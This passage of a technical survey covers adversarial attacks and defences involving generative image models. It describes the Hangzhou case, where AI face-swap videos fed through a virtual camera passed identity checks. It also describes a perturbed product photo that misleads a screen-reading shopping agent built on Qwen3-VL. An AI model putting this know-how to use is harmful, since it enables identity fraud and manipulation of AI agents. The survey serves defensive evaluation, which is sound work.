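| Halving the size | 81.1% | 24.7% | 71.1% | 2.7% | 49.5% |
| Doubling the size | 89.4% | 13.9% | 72.5% | 1.6% | 45.0% |

Awad and colleagues write that JPEG compression improves Tricker's transfer, because recall on other detectors drops from 68.0% to 54.8%. But compression alone gives 55.1%, so Tricker added almost nothing. Compression alone also cut GramNet's recall from 93.5% to 0.5%, which makes the detector useless on many online pictures even without an attack. The table probably exaggerates how much processing weakens Tricker on the same detector, since the processed results include generators absent from its training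 and the unprocessed result of 0.7% doesn't.

The study measures only how many generated images the detectors catch at a fixed threshold, not how many real photographs they wrongly flag. All four detectors are trained classifiers, so the study doesn't cover detectors that test how well an autoencoder can reproduce an image.

### The Hangzhou case

A recent court case in Hangzhou, China, involved a different way of getting past a face check. 马, 于 and 王 (2026) report in *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？*, for China National Radio, that two people obtained strangers' phone numbers, profile pictures and identity details through a foreign social media app. They used AI face-swapping to make videos of the strangers nodding and blinking, the movements many apps request as proof of a live person. A virtual camera app on their phone then supplied the video in place of the camera's picture.

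This got them into the victims' shopping accounts, and they sold the delivery addresses and basket contents. They also took payment for passing identity checks on other people's behalf. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held at first instance that they had infringed the personal information rights of many people and harmed the public interest. The report doesn't identify the type of generative model they used.

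This attack defeated the check that a live person was in front of a real camera. The face matcher correctly recognised the victim's face in the video, whereas a master face or a pair of adversarial glasses works by making the matcher err. Adversarial training or purification would not have helped, because the video contained no adversarial perturbation to resist or remove. A stricter matching threshold would have done little against a good likeness.

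Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told China National Radio that AI video can now also imitate the coloured reflections that some apps produce by flashing the screen. He said such videos are hard to block because an app can't guarantee that its camera data is genuine on a cheap or modified phone, and running elaborate checks on every login may be too expensive. A bank employee said their bank also examines image noise, lighting and depth.

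Wei Jiaqi of the security company Tianyi told the newspaper Science and Technology Daily that face checks should verify the device, detect injected video streams and be tested against the newest generators (崔, 2026, *热点回应丨“AI脸”认证过关，人脸识别安全防护需升级*). His company may profit from such measures, but they address the step that failed in Hangzhou. Both he and Zhang also recommended a second form of identification. The defendants had their victims' phone numbers, but a code sent to those phones would probably have stopped them unless they could intercept it.

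## Training robust classifiers with generated images, from 2019

An attacker can target a generative model that runs at test time, whether as a filter or as the classifier itself. A defender can avoid this by using the generative model only during training. The deployed model is then an ordinary classifier with different weights, and it runs as fast as an undefended one.

### Training on pairs of latent codes

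Jalal and colleagues did this in 2019 with their overpowered attack, which finds pairs of latent codes whose images are close together but get different labels. Their Robust Manifold Defense trains a classifier C to minimise

μ · max over z and z′ of loss(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))) + (1 − μ) · average loss on the training images

where μ sets the balance between the two terms, and G(z) and G(z′) must lie within a fixed distance of each other. Searching over codes involves far fewer dimensions than searching over pixels. It can also find failures that are nowhere near a training image.

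They first trained an MNIST network with Mądry and colleagues' method, against L2 changes of up to 1.5. That method could reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but levelled off at about 90% on test images. They then used a VAE to find 50 pairs, took one small gradient step to bring the classifier's outputs on each pair closer together, and ran five more passes of ordinary adversarial training. They repeated these steps about ten times. The table shows accuracy on real test digits under 40-step PGD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a classifier's outputs on clean and attacked images.

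| Training | L2 budget 1.5 | L2 budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| Robust Manifold Defense | 96.26% | 95.21% |

The last row is hard to believe. Raising the budget to 2.5 lowered the other two networks' accuracy by 14 and 22 points but this one's by only one point, even though changes of that size can make a digit ambiguous to people. PGD may have been getting stuck. Jalal and colleagues don't report a gradient-free attack, the obvious way to check this, so 96.26% is best read as an upper limit.

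The method also depends on a good generator. With too many generated pairs, the classifier overfitted to the generator's artefacts and could end up guessing at random. On CelebA, training reduced how often a gender classifier gave the two images in a close pair different labels, from 57% to 22%, but that test used only generated faces.

### Changes that no norm describes

Stutz and colleagues had found that ordinary attacks push images off the manifold, while on-manifold attacks behave like ordinary test errors. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports the consequence for training: networks trained against either kind of attack had no robustness to the other. Its method therefore trains on both. For a training image g(w) with code w and label y, the classifier f minimises

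max over δ of loss(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max over λ of loss(f(g(w + λ)), y)

The first term changes the pixels by δ and the second changes the code by λ. Each has its own budget.

A defender may also care about a specific kind of change, such as different lighting. A new light source can alter every pixel by a large amount, so no useful limit on pixel changes covers it. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) uses a conditional VAE to learn the allowed changes from examples. The decoder takes the original image x and a code z, and outputs an altered version of x. The defender allows every image the decoder can produce from x when z has norm at most ε. Adversarial training can search over z for the worst of these images, and randomised smoothing applied to z gives a robustness certificate.

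The paper tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures with common corruptions, such as blur and fog. Two networks trained against small pixel changes kept 58% and 60% accuracy at the smallest budget for z, but only 21% and 24% at the largest. Robustness to pixel changes evidently carries over only partly. The learned set is also limited, because neither the training nor the certificate covers changes that the decoder can't produce.

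### Why adversarial training needs more images

The gap between 100% on training digits and 90% on test digits is an example of robust overfitting, which is much worse on photographs. A robust classifier has to get right not only each training image, as an ordinary classifier does, but also every image within the budget around it. It can learn to do this for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images without doing it for new ones. In one run from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), robust accuracy on test images peaked at 54.4% after 91 of 400 passes, then fell to 45.3% by the end.

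Training on more real photographs can make classifiers more robust. In 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.9% with extra photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection and 57.1% without them. But the collection's owners withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures, and many other tasks have no such collection. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) asked whether images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images could replace the extra photographs.

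Their method has three steps:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the original training set.
2. Generate a million images, and let the ordinary classifier label them if the generator doesn't supply labels.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on a mixture of real and generated images.

The last step minimises

α · E[worst-case loss on real images] + (1 − α) · E[worst-case loss on generated images]

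where α is the share of real images in each batch. The labels in step 2 don't have to be perfect. The labelling classifier was normally 95.7% accurate, but one with only 74.5% accuracy still brought the final network to 58.2% robust accuracy, compared with 60.7%.

### Which generators help

The table compares sources of extra images, each at its best mixing ratio. All the networks use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture, and the L-infinity budget is 8/255. A lower FID (Fréchet inception distance) is better.

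| Source of extra images | Type | FID | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 54.4% | |
| Random draws from a Gaussian for each class | Statistical fit | 117.6 | 55.4% | 0.9 |
| VDVAE | VAE | 26.4 | 55.5% | 1.1 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 13.8 | 56.0% | 1.6 |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 2.6 | 58.2% | 3.7 |
| DDPM | Diffusion model | 3.2 | 60.7% | 6.3 |

VDVAE was one of the best VAEs of its time, but its images helped little more than extremely blurry random draws. The difference between the two is too small to be meaningful, since ten networks trained without extra images varied by about 0.4 points. StyleGAN2's gain was about 60% of the diffusion model's, BigGAN's a quarter and VDVAE's a sixth. In an earlier comparison of three generators, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that only DDPM's images prevented robust overfitting.

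The best mixing ratio depends on the generator. For the Gaussian images it was 80% real, and any share of real images from 50% to 90% was better than using real images alone. DDPM's images were good enough to replace the real ones. A network trained only on a million DDPM images reached 58.4%, four points more than one trained on the 50,000 real images.

### Why variety matters

StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but its images improve robustness less, so image quality as measured by FID can't fully explain the benefit. Gowal and colleagues argue that extra images must be varied and add something the training set lacks. Standard augmentation doesn't add what is missing. Mixup, for example, blends pairs of training images, and 90% of its outputs were closer to a training image than to any test image or other mixup output.

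To measure this for generators, Gowal and colleagues put 10,000 training images, 10,000 test images and 10,000 generated images into the feature space of a standard network, then found each generated image's nearest neighbour. With an ideal generator, a third of these neighbours would come from each group. For VDVAE and BigGAN, 76% and 70% of the neighbours were other generated images, so the images were either too alike or too far from real ones. The figure was 45% for StyleGAN2 and 42% for DDPM. The measure separates the weak generators from the strong ones, but the three-point gap between StyleGAN2 and DDPM seems too small to explain the difference in robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues advise interpreting these distances with caution.

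A more direct test supports their account. They trained networks only on generated images, then measured robust accuracy on new images from the same generator and on real test photographs. With BigGAN, the network scored about 95% on new generated images but 43% on real ones. With DDPM, the two scores differed by less than six points. BigGAN's images were evidently too easy and too similar to one another to teach the network much about photographs. Filtering may be partly responsible. Gowal and colleagues made five million BigGAN images and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest, which could have removed unusual ones.

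They also worked out why even the blurry images help. In theory, a network with unlimited capacity needs only accurate labels, few generated images that are adversarial to the labelling classifier, and a generator that has some chance of producing any realistic image. A real network has limited capacity and wastes part of it on unrealistic images, so it also needs the generated images to follow the real distribution closely.

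### Better diffusion models and more computation

Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure but replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model, EDM. With a million generated images, they made each pass 30% real and 70% generated. Over 400 passes of 50,000 images, training used each real photograph 120 times instead of 400, and each generated image 14 times. Adding generated images reduced overfitting. Robust accuracy fell 9.1 points from its peak by the end of training with no generated images, 5.4 points with 100,000, and not at all with 500,000. Beyond that, extra images helped mainly if the network was larger or trained for longer.

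The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The rows for 2020, 2021 and 2023 use the same architecture.

| Year and work | Generated images | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Mądry and colleagues | None | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2020, best without extra data | None | 57.1% | 85.3% |
| 2021, Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 66.1% | 88.7% |
| 2023, Wang and colleagues | 50 million | 70.7% | 93.3% |
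| 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| 2026, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models* | 50 million | 72.0% | 95.1% |

Wang and colleagues credit EDM's lower FID. When they cut EDM's sampling to five steps, the images got worse (FID rose from 1.8 to 35.5) and robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%. That is still higher than the 56.0% reached with BigGAN's images, which had a much lower FID of 13.8. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in other details, but it again suggests that variety matters. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also questions whether image quality is the essential factor.

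In that paper, the classifier trains on the diffusion model's images and also learns to make its internal features for an attacked image resemble the diffusion model's features for the same picture. Matching these features raised a vision transformer's robust accuracy from 71.3% to 72.0% and its clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1%. The paper also shows that generated images now help on ImageNet, where Gowal and colleagues had gained less than a point. With an attack budget of 4/255, four million generated images raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3%, and matching the features added another 2.1 points.

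Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the formula

loss = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The remaining letters are fitted constants, and B and E fall as image quality improves. The first two terms shrink with a larger network and more data, but E doesn't. Even with perfect generated images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%.

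The researchers suspected that some attacked images no longer show their original class. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images, and three people and GPT-4 tried to label those. If people labeled all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The researchers judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid because they had become ambiguous or seemed to show something else. Excluding these raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. All three people belonged to the research team, so the human figure is only a rough estimate.

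### Who leads RobustBench

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network ranked first for this budget in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, and every network in the top ten had trained on generated images or contained a network that had. The table was hardly changing by then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models on it in July, none published after 2024. The 2026 vision transformer would have ranked third in April.

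GANs and VAEs no longer contribute directly to the leading results. The top ten's generated images come from diffusion models and close relatives. Discriminator Guidance, one of the three generators that Bartoldson and colleagues studied, borrows from GANs by using a discriminator to correct a diffusion model's output. On ImageNet, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models* still relies on a VAE because it gets its images from LightningDiT, a diffusion model that works in a VAE's latent space and needs the VAE's decoder to produce the picture.

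### Why adaptive attacks have not broken these networks

Defense-GAN and the filters lost most of their reported robustness once attackers found a usable gradient. Classifiers trained with generated images have an exact gradient from the start. They make no random choices and run no search when classifying an image, so PGD works on them unmodified, without BPDA or EOT. The generated images change only the weights, which the attacker already has in a white-box test.

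Gowal and colleagues ran AutoAttack's black-box attack after its gradient attacks to check for hidden weaknesses. The black-box attack found no further adversarial examples, whereas black-box attacks on Defense-VAE had been more effective than white-box ones.

Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in 2017. RobustBench lists their method at 44.0% under AutoAttack, so years of better attacks have lowered the measured accuracy by less than two points.

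RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, because adaptive attacks often break them. It invites adaptive attacks on the models it lists and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy found. These attacks have shown that some additions to trained networks help less than they first seemed to. MeanSparse, which inserts an extra operation into a trained network, seemed to raise the accuracy under attack of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack using BPDA then lowered it to 73.1%, below the original 73.7%.

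None of these results is a provable guarantee of robustness, and the protection is strongest for the norm used in training. Wang and colleagues' best network trained against L-infinity attacks had 69.8% accuracy under L2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, while the same architecture trained against L2 attacks had 84.9%.

### What the training costs

Each update in adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary update, and generated images help only if training runs long enough to learn from them. Wang and colleagues trained their largest network for 2,000 passes on eight A100 graphics cards. Training the 73.7% network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations on images only 32 pixels wide. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest cards of 2024. They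 conclude that further progress needs better algorithms and architectures.

Robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, but generated images can offset some of this loss. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding a million generated images raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 91.1%. In Gowal and colleagues' tests, images from StyleGAN2, a GAN, raised it by up to 3.5 points, compared with 2.1 for DDPM images, while VDVAE images didn't raise it at all.

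Robust classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unattacked images, though the size of the gap depends on the comparison. Bunzel found that the robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%, and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust models were 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. The leading robust network makes about 6.3 mistakes per hundred unattacked images, compared with 0.5 for the best ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the ten most robust models were 21 points below the best ordinary classifier.

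## Purifying inputs after the arrival of diffusion models, from 2022

Training on generated images protects a classifier only if its owner can retrain it. A purifier works in front of any existing classifier, which made Defense-GAN attractive. But Defense-GAN's generator could not reproduce varied photographs, and much of its apparent robustness came from a search that hid the gradient from attackers. Diffusion models solved the first problem, and purification became popular again.

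### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which needs no search for a latent code. It adds random noise to the input, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and gives the result to the classifier. For an attacked image x_a, the noisy image is

x(t) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises from 0 to 1. The diffusion model then runs its usual denoising process from t back to 0, filling in new detail as it goes.

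"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" (2022) used a diffusion time of t = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0-to-255 scale, five times the attacker's limit of 8 per value. But random changes mostly cancel out across an image's 3,072 values, so the attack would still shift the score of a linear classifier with equal weights about ten times as far as the noise would. The defence therefore depends on the diffusion model not restoring the attacker's pattern.

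Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. Too much noise, however, erases the object itself. They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean original x:

‖purified − x‖ ≤ ‖attack‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂

where γ grows with the noise level and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The bound is never smaller than the attack, so it describes the damage done by noise but can't show that purification helps. In their experiments, robust accuracy first rose with the noise level and then fell, while clean accuracy fell throughout.

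At t = 0.1, DiffPure had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra images had 65.2% robust accuracy. DiffPure also did well against attacks that adversarial training hadn't covered. Under an attack that shifts pixels, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network trained against L-infinity attacks.

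### Why the first attacks were too weak

DiffPure takes 100 denoising steps at t = 0.1, each of which runs a large network. Ordinary backpropagation needs too much memory because it stores the intermediate results of every step. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which finds the gradient by solving a second equation and stores no intermediate results. The method is exact in theory, but solving the equation in finite steps introduces errors.

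Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shorter denoising process than the one the defense uses. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the shorter process resembles the real one and fits in memory. They also found that PGD combined with EOT was much stronger than AutoAttack against diffusion-based purification.

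*DiffAttack* (2023), which is unrelated to the transfer attack of the same name, gives three reasons why earlier attacks failed on these purifiers: gradients that vanish or explode, the memory needed, and randomness. In May 2026, Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, dealt with the memory problem without approximating the gradient. Their framework, MEFA, stores only the image and the random noise at each denoising step. On the way back, it recomputes one step at a time and applies the chain rule:

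∂loss/∂x_t = ∂loss/∂x_(t−1) · ∂x_(t−1)/∂x_t

Memory use stays constant however many steps the purifier takes, and computing time roughly doubles.

The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under different attacks, all with a budget of 8/255. The three tests used different samples of about 510 images, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Test | Gradient through the purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
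|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | AutoAttack | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | PGD | 81.5% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method | PGD | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter process | AutoAttack | 63.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter process | PGD | 46.8% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | PGD | 80.4% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD | 43.5% |

Other evaluations gave results similar to the last row. *ADBM* also computed full gradients and found that DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 41% and 46% across two denoising methods and two step counts. DiffPure is therefore about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017, which scores 44.0% on RobustBench.

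On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, Du and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy from the published 40.9% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.4% to 34% with another. They used only 100 images, so each of their figures could be off by eight or nine points. The Latent Transfer Attack also succeeded through DiffPure, which showed that some attackers don't need the purifier's gradient.

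DiffPure's results under the L2 norm have held up better. Nie and colleagues reported 78.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, and Du and colleagues found 70.0% with a single purification and 77.7% when averaging over 50 purifications. This L2 budget is much tighter than the L-infinity budget of 8/255.

### Randomness and repeated purification

Nie and colleagues had tested a version of DiffPure without randomness in its denoising process. Its robust accuracy was 39.9%, and they concluded that randomness makes the defence stronger. But attacks using exact gradients, averaged over 20 random runs, reduce the random version's accuracy to nearly the same level. Most of its 31-point advantage evidently came from attacks that handled randomness badly. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes the same concern, that randomness may mask the gradient instead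 of removing the weakness.

Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. A classifier using DiffPure may label the same attacked image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so an evaluator who stops at the first wrong answer counts chance errors as successful attacks. DiffAttack reported 46.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure. Du and colleagues ran its attack, purified each resulting image 50 times, averaged the classifier's outputs, and measured 61.6%.

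They recommend this averaging for all randomised purifiers. In three trials of their own attack on the same 60 images, robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one purification per image, but only from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50. Averaging strengthens whichever answer is already more common. On the full sample, it raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 88.8% to 93.3% and lowered its robust accuracy from 43.5% to 41.8%.

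Du and colleagues also tested an energy-based purifier, which moves an image towards higher probability in 1,500 small, partly random steps. With 50 purifications per image, its robust accuracy was 49.8% against attacks using BPDA and 6.1% against attacks using exact gradients.

### What a GAN or VAE does with fine detail

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with purifiers built from NVAE and StyleGAN2. The classifiers detected glasses or smiles on faces in CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution celebrity photographs. The researchers attacked with BPDA and EOT, using a perturbation budget of 16/255.

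| Purifier | Glasses: clean | Glasses: attacked | Smiling: clean | Smiling: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 99.4% | 0.0% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| StyleGAN2, search for a code | 97.8% | 10.8% | 93.5% | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder then search | 99.4% | 26.4% | 93.7% | 0.8% |
| StyleGAN2, encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 40.4% |
| DiffPure, t = 0.5 | 93.8% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 59.1% |

NVAE reproduces its input so closely that it also reproduces the attack. The StyleGAN2 encoder is less exact, which lowers clean accuracy somewhat but removes more of the attack. The table exaggerates DiffPure's lead because BPDA replaces each purifier with the identity function when computing gradients, and this is a close approximation of NVAE but a poor one of a diffusion model. The attack does defeat NVAE, whose robust accuracy is 0.0%, but DiffPure's 90.6% is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

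A faithful autoencoder can still be useful if it discards detail deliberately. Serez, Cristani and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks*, which they presented at a conference in 2025, used the fact that StyleGAN2 and NVAE take a series of latent codes. Early codes mostly control overall features such as the shape of a face, and later ones control fine detail. An attacker with a small budget can change mainly the detail. Their method encodes the image, draws a fresh random code for every level, and mixes the two:

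zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) · encoded codeᵢ + αᵢ · random codeᵢ

When αᵢ is near 0 for early codes and near 1 for late ones, the decoder keeps the overall picture and generates new detail. This needs no further training. With NVAE's 24 codes, for example, the simplest rule sets αᵢ to 1/24, 2/24 and so on up to 1. Two of the three tasks required capping αᵢ at 0.7, because discarding more lowered clean accuracy too much.

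Early codes don't always matter most. The best mixture Serez and colleagues found for telling men from women preserved mainly the third, sixth and seventh of StyleGAN2's 18 codes. Resampling from coarse to fine worked best for identifying people, where the relevant features are spread over more levels.

The three tasks were to classify gender in CelebA-HQ, the identities of 100 people in CelebA, and four body types of cars. The purifier and classifier were attacked together using DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, with gradients averaged over up to 32 random runs. ND-VAE, a purifier trained specifically for each dataset, generally did best on identities and cars, though the new method was competitive. On gender, adversarial training was strongest under the first two attacks but failed under AutoAttack.

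Each test used only 100 images, and the tasks were simple partly because the StyleGAN2 encoders reconstruct images imperfectly. Serez and colleagues didn't run a diffusion purifier, so their experiments don't show that resampling codes is more robust, though they are right that attackers can counter diffusion methods.

### Why realistic compression is harder to attack

Image compression also discards detail. JPEG leaves visible artefacts, but a learned compression model can have a decoder that fills in plausible texture. In August 2025, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, examined whether this makes such a model a better purifier. Training balances the size of the compressed file against two measures of quality:

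loss = file size + λ · distortion − β · realism

Distortion is the difference between an image and its reconstruction. Realism measures how closely the reconstructions as a group match the distribution of natural images. A decoder that replaces a tree's leaves with different, equally convincing leaves introduces some distortion but has high realism.

Two of the models, MRIC and CRDR, have a realism setting, so the researchers could vary realism within one network. They also compared Hyperprior with HiFiC, a related model trained for realism. They tried three attacks: PGD with exact gradients, BPDA, and a version of BPDA that replaces the compression model with a network trained to imitate it. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective attack, or under PGD alone for MRIC.

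| Model | 4/255: low realism | 4/255: high realism | 8/255: low realism | 8/255: high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 21.1% |
| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 21.2% |

JPEG kept 5.2% and 0.2%. Räber and colleagues suggest that realism helps because realistic reconstructions stay close to the images the classifier was trained on, and because the invented detail obscures the attacker's changes. They argue that a hidden gradient doesn't explain the advantage, since the trained stand-in should have given the attacker a usable one.

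The evidence for a difference between the models is good, but the absolute figures may be too high. PGD took only 10 steps by default, and attacks may need more steps to succeed on realistic models. At a budget of 16/255, the high-realism models kept no more than 8%. Realism also can't be sufficient, since NVAE's convincing faces gave no protection; the decoder has to replace detail too.

Compression models are much faster to evaluate than diffusion models, so Räber and colleagues could use all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for most tests. Even 39.0% robust accuracy is well below the 54.3% that adversarial training with generated images has reached at the same budget.

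### A high score under BPDA

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, published in February 2026, tried to avoid the problems of randomness with a purifier that always gives the same output for the same input. It looks near the input for an image that a denoiser changes as little as possible, by minimising

R(x) = (1/σ²) · E[‖x − denoise(x + σξ)‖²]

where ξ is Gaussian noise whose draws stay fixed. An image with low R tends to lie near a local peak in the probability of natural images, where they expect classifiers to be more reliable. At each of 232 steps, the method computes the gradient at a slightly worse nearby point, which steers it away from narrow minima caused by errors in the denoiser.

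With this purifier, a classifier also trained on purified images had 85.7% clean accuracy and 69.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But all the white-box attacks used BPDA, treating the purifier as the identity function. The comparison with earlier purifiers is also uneven, because Hoang and colleagues list DiffPure at 42.2% under BPDA but took that figure from ADBM, which used full gradients. Du and colleagues' tests show how much the choice of gradients can matter, especially for the energy-based purifier, which also searches for more probable images.

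Hoang and colleagues used BPDA because the search and its clipping steps make the purifier hard to differentiate. An attacker could probably still differentiate it by recomputing one step at a time, as in MEFA. Until someone tries this, 69.1% is an upper limit on the purifier's robust accuracy.

The table compares the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 and adds the best adversarially trained network.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack's gradient | Work per image |
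|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, one purification | 88.8% | 43.5% | Exact | 10.6 seconds |
| DiffPure, average of 50 | 93.3% | 41.8% | Exact | About 9 minutes |
| PurSAMERE | 85.7% | 69.1% | BPDA only | 232 search steps |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% | Exact | One pass through the classifier |

The DiffPure times were measured on a 2017 graphics card, with purifications run one after another. Without the purifier, classification took 0.055 seconds. PurSAMERE computes 1,856 gradients through its denoiser, since each of its 232 steps evaluates two points with four noise patterns each.

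### Purifiers for agents that read screens

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, from November 2026, tests purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The agent had to pick a named product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker altered the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which was visible but left the product recognisable.

The main purifier, DC-4, takes four denoising steps and adds more noise to the parts of the page that the agent's vision network responds to most. DC-4+ adds extra noise elsewhere. "Accuracy lost" is the drop on clean pages, in percentage points.

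| Defence | Accuracy lost | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attacker aware of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise only | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The advantage over simple filters is large, but the diffusion purifiers' figures in the last column are again upper limits, because the adaptive attack averaged over only two noise draws per step, compared with 20 in MEFA. The attack covered 60 pages, so DC-4's figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

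Choosing where to add noise didn't help, since DC-4 was about as robust against unaware attackers without its attention map. A purifier that estimated the right noise level for each input kept 56.7%, while one with a fixed level and the same loss on clean pages kept 75.0%.

Text is a bigger obstacle. The diffusion model works on images of 256 × 256 pixels, and shrinking photographs to that size lowered the agent's score on questions about the writing in them by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered the score by 4.0 points, but required a vote over 20 purifications. Each purification takes 1.41 seconds on an H100 graphics card, so running them in sequence takes about 28 seconds per question.

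## Attacks on the VAE inside image generators, and their use to protect pictures, from 2023

Since 2023, researchers have used adversarial perturbations to protect pictures from image generators. These perturbations usually target a VAE, because latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion use one to process images. The VAE's encoder turns an image into a latent code, a diffusion model adds and removes noise in latent space guided by a text prompt, and the VAE's decoder turns the result into a picture.

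A latent diffusion model must pass a photograph through its VAE's encoder to edit it or learn from it. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, point out that people who fine-tune these models usually leave the VAE unchanged. The diffusion model has learned to work in that VAE's latent space, and changing the space could make its results worse. A perturbation that misleads the encoder should therefore work on many models derived from the same original.

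### PhotoGuard

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed that people "immunize" their photographs before posting them. Their method, PhotoGuard, has two versions. The encoder attack solves

minimise over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖², with no pixel value changing by more than ε

where E is the encoder and z_target is the code of, for example, a plain grey picture. This is nearly the latent attack that Kos and colleagues used on VAEs in 2017, with a fixed budget instead of a penalty on the size of the change. It takes 200 PGD steps with a budget of 16/255.

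The encoder attack doesn't stop the model from following the text prompt. When Salman and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion to turn a protected photo of two men at a tennis match into a wedding picture, it still drew two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. Their second version, the diffusion attack, targets the finished edit:

minimise over δ: ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖²

where f is the whole process from encoding to decoding. With this version, the wedding suits disappeared. But the gradient has to pass through every denoising step, which needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte graphics card had, so they backpropagated through only a few steps. *MIRAGE* (2026) gives this cost as the reason why several protections have concentrated on models with a VAE encoder.

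Salman and colleagues made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared each edit of a protected photo with the same edit of the unprotected one. A higher FID or a lower PSNR means the protection changed the result more.

| Protection | FID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | 82.6 | 19.2 dB |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 14.9 dB |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 13.6 dB |

These figures measure only how much the edits changed, so a different but equally convincing edit would score as well as a failed one. The test also used one random seed per photo, chosen because it gave a realistic edit of the unprotected version. Someone editing a protected photo could try many seeds.

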